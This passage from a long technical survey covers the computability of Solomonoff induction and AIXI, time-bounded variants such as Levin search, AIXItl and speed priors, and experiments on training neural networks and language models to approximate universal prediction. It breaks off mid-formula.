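Forecasts are harder to approximate than M itself. A forecast is the ratio M(xa)/M(x), and the estimates of both parts rise as the search goes on, so the ratio can move either way. If the estimates of M(xa) and M(x) are 0.10 and 0.125, the forecast is 0.8. If the search then finds a 3-bit program that prints x followed by some other symbol, the forecast drops to 0.4. Forecasts converge, so they are limit computable, but nobody can tell when one is final or whether it is currently too high or too low. If we delete the programs that stop printing,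 the resulting version of M is not even limit computable on some universal machines, because keeping a program requires knowing that it will print forever.

### Near-ties between actions

AIXI has to use its forecasts to assign each action a value, then choose the action with the highest value. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) found that AIXI is not limit computable, but that an agent whose expected reward is always within ε of the best possible can be.

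The difference comes from near-ties. Suppose an agent has two buttons and an infinite list of programs. The first button always gives a total reward of 0.5. The second gives the same reward, reduced by 2^(−i−1) for each program i that never halts. The agent's rule is to press the second button if the two are equal. After seeing the first 50 programs halt, it knows that the rewards differ by at most 2^(−51), or about 4 × 10^(−16). But a single later program that never halts would still make the first button the right choice. To choose correctly, the agent must know whether every program on the list halts, and no method of revising guesses settles on the right answer for every such list.

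Now suppose the agent only needs to be within 0.01 of the best value. It can keep its current choice until the estimate for the other button is ahead by more than 0.005. Once the estimates have nearly settled, a near-tie no longer causes switching, and the agent settles permanently on a choice whose value is at most little more than 0.005 below the best. Leike and Hutter get the same effect by rounding the values to a grid. The tolerance can also shrink towards zero over the agent's lifetime, at any computable rate, so the restriction is mild.

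Allowing an agent to fall slightly short of optimal does not make it computable. For one specially built universal machine, Leike and Hutter show that any agent within 1/9 of optimal must solve the halting problem. Their proof uses an environment in which, after a certain signal, one action gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The other gives 1 forever if program number n halts, and otherwise the environment ends. This environment has so much weight in the mixture that the right action is always better by at least 1/8. An agent within 1/9 of optimal must therefore choose it, which reveals whether the program halts. The difficulty comes from having to learn the environment. If the agent already knows a computable law for its environment, and its discounting is also computable, an ordinary program can find actions within any chosen ε of optimal.

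Exact AIXI is uncomputable on every universal machine. If it were computable, a computable world could simulate it and give the agent no reward while it acted as AIXI would, and the maximum reward forever after it did anything else. In that world, AIXI's expected reward from following its own policy would eventually fall to almost zero. Deviating would then have a higher expected reward, which contradicts the definition of AIXI's policy as the one that maximizes expected reward.

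The original infinite-horizon definition of AIXI also had a flaw, because it counted rewards only in futures that last forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and then zero reward forever. Under the original definition, the agent chooses the second action. The agent must also know which worlds never end, and on some machines this prevents even an ε-optimal agent from being limit computable. Leike and Hutter's corrected definition counts every reward the agent receives, which makes the ε-optimal agent limit computable on every machine.

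The better-known negative result, that AIXI itself is not limit computable, was proved using the original definition and a specially built machine. Under the corrected definition, Leike and Hutter prove that ties can prevent an agent that is optimal in one particular environment from being limit computable, but they do not prove this for AIXI's own mixture.

We can only approximate M, and the similar mixture that AIXI uses to model the world, from below. Writers often say the same of AIXI as a whole, but it isn't true of AIXI's decisions. An action isn't a number, and its value is a ratio, like a forecast, so estimates of that value can rise or fall. With more computing, the chosen action eventually becomes nearly optimal, but we can't tell when that has happened.

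### Procedures with a limit on time

Several procedures avoid the open-ended search by restricting or penalising the time that programs take. Leonid Levin described the oldest, Levin search, in 1973. It works on problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. It runs all programs side by side, gives each ℓ-bit program a share 2^(−ℓ) of the total time, and checks whatever they print. If some ℓ-bit program can find and check a solution in t steps, Levin search needs about 2^ℓ × t steps, up to a small constant factor. Since 2^ℓ does not depend on the size of the problem, Levin search is as fast as the best program for the job, up to a constant factor. But that factor is enormous. If the best program has 100 bits and takes a million steps, the search takes about 10^36 steps, or 40 billion years on a computer performing 10^18 steps a second.

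Hutter wanted a similar guarantee for agents. The best conceivable result would be an agent that takes time t per cycle and is at least as intelligent as any program that takes time t. Hutter doubted that such an agent exists and settled for one that is slower by a constant factor. This agent, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. Each candidate must output an estimate of its own future reward along with its action. AIXItl works as follows:

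1. Before it starts, it goes through all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps the programs that provably never overestimate their expected reward.
2. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program of at most l bits for up to t steps.
3. It takes the action of the program with the highest estimate.

The proofs are necessary because otherwise a useless program could be selected by always reporting the maximum. By these provable estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits whose estimates have a short enough proof, but the guarantee doesn't cover excellent programs that lack such a proof.

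According to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, each cycle takes time proportional to 2^l × t, and the initial search through proofs of length up to L takes time proportional to L² × 2^L. With l = 100, the factor 2^l is about 1.3 × 10^30, so even if t is a microsecond, choosing one action takes about 4 × 10^16 years. A 100-bit program is only about twelve characters of text, and at 1,000 bits, still a very short program, the factor is about 10^301.

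Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior (2002) instead gives slow programs less weight, which makes prediction computable. In a variant that Filan, Leike and Hutter proposed in 2016, an ℓ-bit program that takes t steps to print the data has a weight of 2^(−ℓ)/t. A 10-bit program that takes 4,096 steps therefore has an eighth of the weight of a 15-bit program that takes 16 steps, although Solomonoff's prior would give the shorter program 32 times the weight of the longer one. After T steps, all the programs that haven't finished can together add at most 1/T to the sum, whereas M has no such upper limit.

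Filan and colleagues proved that their variant predicts well whenever the true probabilities can be estimated in polynomial time, that is, time bounded by some fixed power of the length of the data. Computing the variant's forecasts always takes more than polynomial time, and in general the time can be doubly exponential in the length of the data. Irregular data take especially long, because 1/T must be small compared with the total weight of the data, which is below about 2^(−n) for n random bits.

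Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) is a program that can rewrite itself. It starts with any method of choosing actions, perhaps AIXItl, and uses part of its time to search for proofs about its own code. Its axioms describe its hardware, software and goal, along with its assumptions about the environment. It rewrites its code only after proving that doing so now brings more expected reward than continuing to search. Because continuing to search includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, each rewrite is the best available choice according to the axioms. But the machine may never rewrite itself, because there is no limit on how long the search may take and Gödel's incompleteness theorem means that some useful rewrites may have no proof. If it finds no rewrite it can prove useful, it keeps running its starting program, with less computing time than that program would have had without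 the search.

### A sequence that defeats the predictor

The method used to construct a sequence against M also works against any program that makes predictions. Suppose a predictor guesses 0 first and afterwards always repeats the last bit. If each bit of the sequence is the opposite of the predictor's guess, the result is the trivial pattern 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the predictor is wrong every time. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, points out that such a sequence is always about as simple as the predictor, because a program for it needs only the predictor's code and an instruction to flip the output. A predictor that randomises its guesses does no better than chance if the sequence always continues with the bit it considers less likely.

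It follows that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of about n or more. Otherwise, the sequence it fails to learn would be among those it is supposed to learn. A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. Always guessing 0, for example, eventually works on a million random bits followed by endless zeros.

Legg also shows that about n bits are enough. The predictor has a number h built in, which is how many programs of at most n bits print forever. To predict the next bit, it runs every program of at most n bits until h of them have printed far enough, then follows one that agrees with the data. Eventually, only the programs that print forever can print that far, so the predictor learns any sequence that one of them prints. Storing h takes about n bits. It has to be built in because it contains information about halting that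 no general method can calculate.

Beyond some level of complexity, nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level. Suppose a short program searched through all proofs until it found a proof that some predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to a million. The program would need only about 20 bits to specify "a million", plus a fixed amount of code. Since this short program prints the predictor, the predictor would be simple too, which contradicts the theorem that such a predictor must be complex. Legg estimates that for reasonable axioms the limit is a complexity of around 1,000, and concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

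These results exclude a short algorithm that learns everything, but they don't exclude a large trained network, whose complexity can include whatever it absorbed from its data. They also set a strict standard, since the predictor must eventually stop making mistakes on every sequence up to the given complexity. Legg traces the difficulty to sequences that take extremely long to compute. A predictor of fixed, small size can learn every sequence with a program that, from some point on, prints the nth bit in fewer than 2^n steps, so the sequence that defeats it must take longer to compute. This predictor runs all programs of at most n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and uses the first one that matches the data. It is far too slow to use in practice, since predicting the 21st bit takes about 4 trillion steps and predicting the 101st takes about 6 × 10^60.

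### When two approximations disagree

The two best-known problems with Solomonoff induction are that its predictions depend on the choice of universal machine and that it is uncomputable. Defenders reply that the choice matters less as data accumulate and that computable approximations can stand in for the ideal. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Sven Neth argues that nobody can rely on both replies. The predictions of different universal priors converge because each prior assigns positive probability to everything the others do. But Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable prior assigns zero probability to some computable sequence constructed to defeat it. Two computable approximations can therefore rule out different sequences, in which case their predictions are not guaranteed to converge.

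As a crude example, suppose one predictor treats every sequence as fair coin tosses and another includes "all zeros" among its hypotheses. On an endless run of zeros, the first keeps assigning a probability of one half to the next 0, while the second's probability rises close to one. Neth also cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to something another rules out, it must also give positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same data.

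A defender could reply that the uncomputable prior represents the agent's real beliefs and that the approximation is only a tool for reporting them. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have uncomputable beliefs, since everything it does depends on something computable. A defender could also require that all acceptable approximations rule out the same sequences, but this assumes more about the world than that it is computable, and Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid such extra assumptions. A stronger assumption may still be acceptable. Predictors based on speed priors for different machines will agree in the long run on any source whose probabilities can be computed quickly, and the assumption that the world is such a source is much weaker than most assumptions in statistics.

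Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, puts a number on how far a computable predictor falls behind. Let ξ be a mixture that gives positive weight to every computable sequence, ρ any fixed computable predictor, and w the weight in ξ of a sequence built to defeat ρ. Over the first H bits, the KL divergence of ρ from ξ satisfies

D ≥ w × H × log₂(8/5) − 1.

The sequence always continues with a bit to which ρ gives a probability of at most 5/8. (The limit is 5/8 instead of 1/2 because the construction uses slightly rounded forecasts.) After H bits, ρ gives the sequence a probability of at most (5/8)^H, while ξ gives it at least w. The extra log loss on this sequence therefore grows in proportion to H, and the sequence occurs with probability at least w, so no single computable predictor can keep its divergence below a fixed limit at every horizon.

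How soon this matters depends on w. If w is 2^(−20), the bound is above zero only after about 1.5 million bits and reaches 10 bits after 17 million. If w is 2^(−100), the bound isn't above zero until about 2 × 10^30 bits. Under a universal prior, w can be very small when ρ is complex, because the sequence that defeats a complex predictor can be just as complex. The result rules out a single computable predictor that is good enough forever, which no application needs, but it allows a different predictor for each horizon. It also doesn't apply to a mixture over a narrower class of environments.

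### What limited computation can guarantee

A more modest aim is to match every pattern that can be found with limited computation. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, does this for beliefs about mathematics. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to statements that nobody has proved or refuted, such as the claim that a certain distant digit of π is 7. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning doesn't help much here, because it assumes the reasoner already knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs.

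Garrabrant and colleagues treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays a dollar if the statement is true. Their criterion is that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If tickets betting that a distant digit is a seven kept selling at 30 cents and only one in ten paid out, a trader could make unlimited profits by selling them, so the price must fall to about 10 cents unless some quick calculation predicts the digits better. The algorithm considers more and more traders, and each day sets prices that leave them almost nothing to gain. It also handles self-defeating statements without contradiction. If a statement is true exactly when its price that day is below 50 cents, the price approaches 50 cents, much as the reflective oracle answers the liar program at random.

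Logical induction is computable, and the probabilities it assigns to a logical statement can improve long before there is a proof. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees don't give a practical limit on how long the probabilities take to become accurate. Logical induction still shows that good reasoning under limited computation can be defined precisely.

The theory relevant to efficiency concerns time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys it. A typical problem is to decide whether some program of at most s bits prints a given string within t steps. Unlike K, this is computable, since a computer can try every program, but that takes about 2^s × t steps. Whether there is a much faster method is an open question. Many of the results in the survey show that a fast test for telling compressible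 data from random data is enough to build a learning algorithm, even though the test only detects that there is a pattern and a learner has to find it. Some of the results use estimates of time-bounded complexity to carry out a time-bounded version of Solomonoff induction.

Cryptography suggests that no fast method works for all data. Suppose a secure generator stretches a 256-bit secret key into a million bits that look random, and a 1,000-bit program containing the key prints them all. Solomonoff induction would make fewer than 1,000 wrong guesses. A predictor that runs in a reasonable time would make about 500,000, since doing noticeably better would break the generator's security. Goldberg and colleagues note that the most general learning problems are intractable if standard cryptographic conjectures hold, but more restricted ones are more likely to have efficient algorithms. Ordinary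 text and images are not designed to hide their patterns, so a fast learner may get much closer to the ideal on them than on encrypted data, though experiments are needed to find out how close.

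## Can a neural network be trained to imitate Solomonoff induction?

Levin search and its relatives have to run programs every time they need an answer. With a neural network, we could do that work during training instead. We would run a huge number of random programs, train a network to predict what they print, and then freeze it. If the training went perfectly, one pass through the network would give the forecast that a long search would have reached. In this approach, called amortised inference, the work of the search is done once, during training, and each later prediction takes little computation.

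### Why low log loss leads to a Bayesian mixture

The coin from the first section shows why this could work. Suppose we generate 1,000 short sequences, half with a fair coin and half with one that lands heads nine times in ten, and train a network on them without labeling which coin produced each. On average, 700 sequences start with heads and 530 with two heads. After one head, the forecast with the lowest log loss is the share of sequences that continue with another head, 530/700, or about 0.76, which is the number Bayes' rule gave. We don't have to build Bayes' rule, or even the existence of two coins, into the network, because the frequencies in the data already reflect the calculation.

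In general, each training sequence comes from a task ν, which we draw with probability w(ν). The overall probability of a sequence x is then ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x), which is the Bayesian mixture over tasks. Li and Teng split the average log loss of a predictor ρ into two parts:

Loss(ρ) = H(ξ) + D(ξ‖ρ).

The entropy H(ξ) is the loss of the mixture, and no predictor can avoid it. The KL divergence D is zero only if ρ gives every sequence the same probability as ξ, so the mixture is the best possible predictor. The mixture's forecasts change as evidence arrives, so a network that matches them must adapt to each new sequence even though its weights are fixed. It does this through its context, the earlier symbols it receives as input. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews this line of work and argues that training large language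 models has the same effect.

The formula also shows why a low loss doesn't prove that a network is close to the ideal. For two tosses in the coin example, the entropy is 1.74 bits, so a network with a loss of 1.80 bits is 0.06 bits from the mixture. Someone who didn't know the mixture couldn't tell whether the gap was 0.06 bits or 0.6. Suwandi likewise warns that a measured training loss doesn't guarantee a small divergence. To measure closeness directly, researchers need a set of tasks whose exact mixture they can compute.

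### A Solomonoff prior with limits

To make the mixture resemble Solomonoff's, the tasks should be random programs. Nobody can compute M(x), but running random programs gives samples from M, except that some programs run or print forever. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore set limits of L bits on the program, s steps on its running time and n symbols on its output. For strings x of at most n symbols, the bounded prior is

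M_{s,L,n}(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over programs p of at most L bits whose output within s steps begins with x.

Longer strings get zero. A 12-bit program that takes 5,000 steps to print x adds nothing to this sum if s is 1,000, but adds 1/4,096 if s is 10,000. As all three limits grow, the sum rises towards M(x). With enough samples, the share of outputs that begin with x approaches the bounded prior, so a network that learned those frequencies perfectly would approach M as the limits grew.

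Some programs stop printing before they reach n symbols. Grau-Moya and colleagues count the training loss only up to the point where the output ends, so the network learns the normalised version of M, in which the predicted probabilities add up to one. If they marked the end of the output with a special symbol instead, the network would learn the unnormalised version.

Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that the mixture stays universal when programs are drawn in almost any computable way, not only by fair coin tosses, as long as every finite program can still occur and no single infinite program has positive probability. Changing the odds has the same effect as keeping the fair coin and switching to another universal machine. Developers can therefore favour useful programs without ruling any out, but their choice will affect early forecasts, as the choice of machine always does.

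### What the argument assumes

The network must be able to represent the mixture, and training must find weights that do. Grau-Moya and colleagues call both assumptions unrealistic. In the obvious design, each layer simulates one step, so following programs for 1,000 steps would take about 1,000 layers, each wide enough to run many programs side by side. Their largest transformer, the kind of network used in language models, had six layers. A small network can still succeed when there is a shortcut, such as recognising a loop from its first few outputs.

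The argument also assumes unlimited data. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained each network on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences. Their machine language has seven instructions, so there are 40 million ways to write the first nine instructions of a program, and each would come up fewer than twice on average. For longer programs, the network has to generalise from programs whose outputs it was trained on to other programs, and the convergence proof doesn't cover this.

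Finally, the context must be long enough. A network that receives only the last 256 symbols can't detect that a random-looking block repeats every 300 symbols. Suwandi shows that limited context or memory can leave a gap that no amount of training removes, and even a small gap can seriously hurt performance on rare tasks.

### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind were the first to train networks on the output of a universal machine. Their language, BrainPhoque, is a variant of a minimal programming language from 1993. Its instructions move left or right along a tape of memory cells, add or subtract one, open or close a loop, and print the current cell. Any string of instructions is a valid program. The machine draws each instruction only when one is required, much as Solomonoff's machine takes coin tosses from its input tape. Each program could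 use 200 memory cells, run for up to 1,000 steps, and print up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17.

Only about one in 5,000 random programs printed anything other than a simple regular pattern. The researchers collected these programs and fitted a model that predicts each instruction from the previous two. Drawing programs from the model raised their share from 0.02% to 2.5%, which they report as a 137-fold improvement. One change was that the model's programs almost never added one and then immediately subtracted it. In the January 2024 version of the paper, however, the networks had trained only on the original sample, because the team hadn't had time to retrain them.

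The team compared five architectures, each in three sizes. The Transformer and the LSTM were the most successful. The Transformer, the usual architecture of language models, processes all the symbols in its context together. The LSTM is an older design that takes in one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. The others were a plain recurrent network and two versions of it that add a stack or a tape as extra memory. Even the biggest networks were tiny by current standards, and the largest Transformer had a width of only 256.

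Separate networks were trained on each of three kinds of data. The most informative was a set of variable-order Markov sources, in which the next bit depends on the last few bits, and how many of them matter depends on their values. For example, the probability that the next bit is 1 might be 0.8 after a 0, 0.3 after 01 and 0.6 after 11. An efficient algorithm called Context Tree Weighting computes the exact Bayesian mixture over all such sources up to a chosen order, which was 24 here. Performance was measured by regret, the extra log loss compared with someone who knows the source. Over 6,000 test sequences of 256 bits, the largest Transformer matched the exact mixture, and the largest LSTM matched it or came very close.

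This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce a nearly exact Bayesian predictor. But half of the sources in the mixture are single biased coins, and another eighth depend only on the previous bit, so a network can predict well on average and still make errors on complicated sources. The networks were less accurate when the next bit depended on a moderate number of earlier bits. The mixture also leaves out most programs, such as one that multiplies numbers.

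Another set of networks was trained on 15 algorithmic tasks at once, including reversing a string, adding binary numbers and sorting. The largest Transformer clearly did best. This shows that the network could learn algorithms, but it doesn't show that the network was close to an ideal, because there was no exact mixture to compare it with.

The BrainPhoque data were the closest to Solomonoff's mixture, but nobody could compute the ideal loss on them either, so the researchers used an upper limit. If a program of ℓ instructions prints a sequence, the mixture's loss on that sequence is at most ℓ × log₂ 7 bits, or about 28 bits for ten instructions. Every network had a lower average loss than this limit, without seeing the programs. The limit is loose, though, because it counts only one program for each sequence. Many programs print a long run of zeros, for example, and together they could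 bring the ideal loss down to a few bits. A network's loss could therefore be well below the limit and still far above the ideal.

The networks trained on BrainPhoque also did somewhat better than random guessing on other data. The Transformers had slightly higher accuracy on the algorithmic tasks, and LSTMs retrained on a two-symbol version of BrainPhoque transferred best to the Markov sources. This suggests that random programs contain some widely useful patterns.

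When the researchers tested the networks on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the Transformers got much worse soon after symbol 256, and were often about ten times worse than the other architectures. The LSTMs did best. A likely reason for the Transformers' decline is that they tag each symbol with its position and were never trained on a tag above 256. Solomonoff induction tends to improve as a sequence gets longer, so these Transformers had learned to imitate it, at best, only over the length of their training sequences.

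### Random networks instead of random programs

Simulating a Turing machine is a slow way to make training data, because graphics chips are built for the arithmetic that neural networks use. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) used random neural networks as the programs instead. When a string of random characters passes through an LSTM with random weights, the output is no longer pure noise, since some characters and patterns recur. Passing the output through more random LSTMs adds structure that a predictor can learn.

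Bloem's theory connects this to the universal prior. With a suitable class of networks, n + 2 rounds produce a distribution that dominates the output of a universal machine run for n steps, in the same sense that M dominates every computable law. However, the constant can be very large. If a random LSTM had a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out a step of the machine correctly, each step would add about 20 bits to the possible loss, and 1,000 steps would add about 20,000 bits. The theorem therefore covers every fixed time limit but does not give dominance over the full prior.

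Bloem trained Transformers of four sizes on about 20 million strings of 512 characters, then tested them, without further training, on Wikipedia, a German book and computer code. They predicted this real-world data better than a Markov model fitted to the same context, and larger networks did better than smaller ones. When Bloem generated the training data with Grau-Moya and colleagues' universal machine instead of LSTMs, the resulting network did worse. Bloem suggests that the LSTMs may fit more computation into the same time, or may happen to favour patterns common in language.

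On most of the artificial tests, the networks did not beat the Markov model. One test repeatedly gives six random bits followed by the same six in reverse. Half the bits are predictable, so the lowest possible loss is 0.5 bits per character, but the networks did not solve this test. Bloem acknowledges that a truly universal model should have no trouble with such tasks. The method produced useful transfer to text and code, but the results on simple tests with known answers show that the networks were not close to the ideal.

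The transfer also saved some later training. When Bloem trained a pretrained network further on Wikipedia or Linux source code, it reached about the same final loss as a fresh network with roughly a million fewer strings. This comparison leaves out the 20 million synthetic strings used for pretraining, which is worthwhile only if many later tasks use the pretrained network.

### Letting a second network choose the programs

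Both experiments drew their programs or networks from a fixed distribution. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) instead trained a second network, the generator, to write the programs. It uses a language much like BrainPhoque, with ten added shortcuts for common operations and an instruction that reads random bytes. The other network, the learner, is trained to predict the programs' output. Both networks are Transformers that start with random weights.

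The generator needs a reward that picks out useful programs. Rewarding unpredictable output would fail because programs that print random bytes would score highly. Cowsik and colleagues compare the learner's current weights with those at the halfway point of its training so far. A program gets a high reward if its output would push the weights strongly along the line of that change. Patterns the learner has mastered hardly change the weights, and random bytes push them in unrelated directions, so both get little reward.

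The learners had fewer than 25 million adjustable weights and trained on up to 34 billion bytes. They never trained on natural data, but their loss on text, images, speech, music and code fell steadily as the researchers used more computing power, C. The results fit the curve

Loss = E + A × C^(−b),

where E is a floor that more computing cannot remove. For web text, b was 0.123, so ten times the computing removed about a quarter of the loss above the floor. Published values for models trained directly on text are between 0.048 and 0.099. This comparison can mislead, because b describes only how quickly the loss approaches its own floor. Cowsik and colleagues expect a higher floor for a learner that has never seen natural data, since no amount of self-play can teach it facts about a particular world.

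They also trained learners on programs drawn from a fixed prior that favours short ones. This set-up is the closest to Solomonoff's, and learners did far worse in it. The table gives results in bits per byte for learners with a million weights. Random guessing scores 8.

| Test data | Programs chosen by the generator | Programs from the fixed prior |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 7.75 |
| C source code | 4.16 | 7.92 |
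| DNA | 2.29 | 3.02 |
| 8-bit audio | 2.27 | 3.93 |
| Arithmetic | 0.22 | 7.94 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 |

The DNA file uses only eight symbols, so encoding it with equal probability for each would take 3 bits per symbol. The fixed-prior learner had apparently learned little beyond which symbols occur.

The arithmetic result, a loss of 7.94 bits per byte, is even more telling. In this language, a program of six instructions and an end mark can print 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. With 19 possible symbols at each place, that program is about 30 bits long, so the ideal mixture would lose at most 30 bits on the entire sequence. At 7.94 bits per byte, the learner would lose more than that on the first four bytes. If the test sequences were similarly simple, the learner was very far from the mixture that generated its training data.

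The likely cause is that such sequences are rare. Of 164 million programs sampled from the fixed prior, 1,526 (about one in 107,000) printed an arithmetic sequence. A network that failed on them completely would raise its average loss by less than 0.0001 bits per byte, so training puts almost no pressure on it to learn them. The same sample contained no Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic sequences. The generator found all four kinds by round 512, after proposing roughly half a million new programs.

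The learner could also pick up new rules from examples in its context. With enough examples, it almost always reversed strings, recalled pairs and tracked a stack of items correctly. When adding two bytes, it began to get the four low-order bits right after about four examples and the four high-order bits after eight. Learners trained on the fixed prior showed little of this ability. Solomonoff induction would also adapt this way, but we can't tell from these results how many examples it would have needed.

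These results therefore show useful transfer, not closeness to an exact ideal. The generator keeps changing the distribution of programs, so there is no single fixed mixture to compare the learner with. Natural data also influenced the design slightly, because the researchers tuned the training settings using the loss on web text and DNA. Universality isn't always an advantage, either. Training on random grammars, which resemble the nested structure of language, gave better results on text and code but worse ones on images, music and speech.

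Self-play before ordinary training reduced the amount of natural data needed. A learner with 24 million weights finished training with 320 million bytes of audio instead of 496 million, and 421 million bytes of images instead of 588 million. These totals count repeated passes over the same files and exclude the resources used for self-play. The difference in loss between training with and without self-play had narrowed considerably by the end.

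### Learning the prior from a dataset

Cowsik and colleagues' generator adapts its prior to the learner. Another possibility is to adapt the prior to the data people want to predict. Solomonoff induction predicts a single sequence, whereas developers train a network on many separate sequences and expect it to predict a new one. Joining the sequences end to end would create a single sequence but add misleading information, such as the order of the files.

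*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) puts weights on universal machines as well as on programs. Each sequence in the dataset raises the weights of the machines that gave it a high probability. Suppose one machine needs a 4-bit program to alternate 0 and 1, another needs only a 3-bit program, and both start with equal weight. Each long alternating sequence in the dataset doubles the second machine's weight relative to the first. After five such sequences, the second machine has about 97% of the weight, and the predictor will recognise the next alternating sequence sooner.

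Young proves that the resulting predictor is still a form of Solomonoff induction, because a mixture of universal mixtures is itself a universal mixture. Its total extra loss, compared with a predictor that knows the true source of the dataset, is at most the complexity of that source under the starting weights. If that complexity is 10,000 bits and the dataset has a million sequences, the average extra loss is at most 0.01 bits per sequence. The starting weights still have to be chosen, but their effect on the average loss shrinks as the dataset grows. The theorem applies to a predictor with unlimited computing power, so it defines an ideal for learning from a dataset but doesn't show that any network comes close to it.

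## Do large language models already approximate universal prediction?

Developers train large language models mostly on human-written text, not on the output of random programs. Some researchers nevertheless think that this training leads to something like Solomonoff induction. The strong form of the claim is that training approximates Solomonoff induction, or produces a model that does so as it processes text. The weak form is that compressing enough varied data moves a model in that direction. Genewein and colleagues defend the weak form. They describe pre-training, the first stage of training, as a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression that improves with scale, but they call the supporting arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

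A method called arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. If a model's total log loss on a text is 1,000 bits, anyone who has the model can store the text in about 1,000 bits.

### What to compare with what

A chatbot can name the capital of France and a Solomonoff predictor that has seen no data can't, but this is weak evidence about which is the better predictor, because only the chatbot has been trained. As with AIXI, a fair comparison either scores the chatbot's whole training process over a lifetime of learning, as Genewein and colleagues suggest, or first gives the Solomonoff predictor the chatbot's training data.

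Dominance shows how much this matters, because a computable predictor can beat M by at most about the length of its program. A trained model with 10 billion weights of 16 bits each may take 160 billion bits to describe, so it could beat an untrained M by up to about that much. But the code that trained it, including a seed for the random starting weights, might fit into a million bits. If we score the model as it learns, from its first prediction to its last, M can do worse by only about a million bits in total. Over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), that is a millionth of a bit per token.

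This bound limits how much worse the ideal can perform than the network. Showing that the network approximates the ideal requires a bound in the other direction, on how much worse the network can perform.

### Networks that could contain programs

*Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (Young and Witbrock, 2024) proposes that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing predictor. The paper covers both a trained model reading a prompt and the training itself.

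Young and Witbrock's first argument is that networks can run any program. A recurrent network, which feeds its output back into itself, can imitate a universal Turing machine with only 1,058 neurons if its numbers have unlimited precision. Their second argument uses the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a random network contains small subnetworks that would do about as well as the whole network if trained alone. They infer that a random network already contains something close to every program, and that training gives more weight to the relevant ones, much as Bayes' rule would.

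Neither argument shows that the network gives each program the right weight in the mixture. Young and Witbrock suggest building a mixture by averaging the weights of networks that each imitate one program, but averaging networks' weights doesn't generally average their forecasts. For example, a network that multiplies its input by two weights returns the input unchanged if both weights are 1 or both are −1. Averaging the weights of these two networks gives a network with both weights at 0, which always returns 0 instead of the input.

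Young and Witbrock also report evidence against their hypothesis. Delétang and colleagues found that transformers generalise well on tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory, and less well as tasks come closer to needing a full Turing machine. Young and Witbrock therefore consider that a transformer may be more like a mixture of simpler machines. They give an analogy and results about what networks could represent, but no error bound.

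### A proof based on compression

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, present their result as a mathematical proof. The construction has four steps:

1. Use the language model and arithmetic coding to compress a text x.
2. Write a program that contains the model, the compressed text, the number of decoding steps and a random seed. It restores x and then generates a continuation.
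3. Build the model into the universal machine, so that the program no longer has to include it.
4. Add up 2^(−ℓ) for these programs over all seeds, and call the total M̄(x).

These are only some of the programs that print x, so M̄(x) ≤ M(x). Training lowers the loss, which shortens the compressed text and raises M̄(x). Wan and Mei conclude that training approximates M.

But a lower bound can rise without coming close to its limit, and the approximate forecast is a ratio of two such bounds. Suppose M(x) is 0.1 and M(xa) is 0.05, so the ideal forecast for a is 0.5. If the lower bound M̄(x) is 0.01, then M̄(xa) could be anything from 0 to 0.01, and the approximate forecast could be anything from 0 to 1. Wan and Mei connect the two forecasts with an "≈" sign but don't bound the error.

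The third step causes a deeper problem. Once the machine contains the model, M depends on the model that is supposed to approximate it, and each change to the weights changes the target. The same construction works for a predictor that treats all text as coin tosses. The construction does reproduce the language model's forecasts, but only because it uses that model to compress the text. These problems leave the argument with only a correct inequality and an analogy.

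Wan and Mei also used the theory to recommend filling a prompt with examples where the model gives the right answer a low probability. On spam detection, emotion recognition and news classification, such examples helped more than examples where that probability was already high, especially with smaller models. The result is useful, but it's weak evidence for the theory, because anyone who thinks that models learn more from their mistakes would have predicted it too.

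### A bound for a learner with background knowledge

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) begin *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* by explaining why every learner needs a bias. Suppose a function takes and returns whole numbers from 0 to 18, and we know that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. 19^16 functions fit these values, and they are split evenly among the 19 possible values of f(0). A learner that considers them all equally likely has therefore learned nothing about f(0). Most people would guess f(x) = x, but a cubic formula (with arithmetic that wraps around at 19) fits just as well and gives f(0) = 9. Success on earlier problems can't justify the preference for f(x) = x, because those problems leave the next one undetermined, just as the three known values leave f(0) undetermined.

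Ebtekar and colleagues use Solomonoff's bias towards short programs, but let the programs look up background information q, such as a snapshot of the web. They prove that for any predictor p and any data x,

Loss(M with q) − Loss(p) ≤ I(p : x | q) + a constant,

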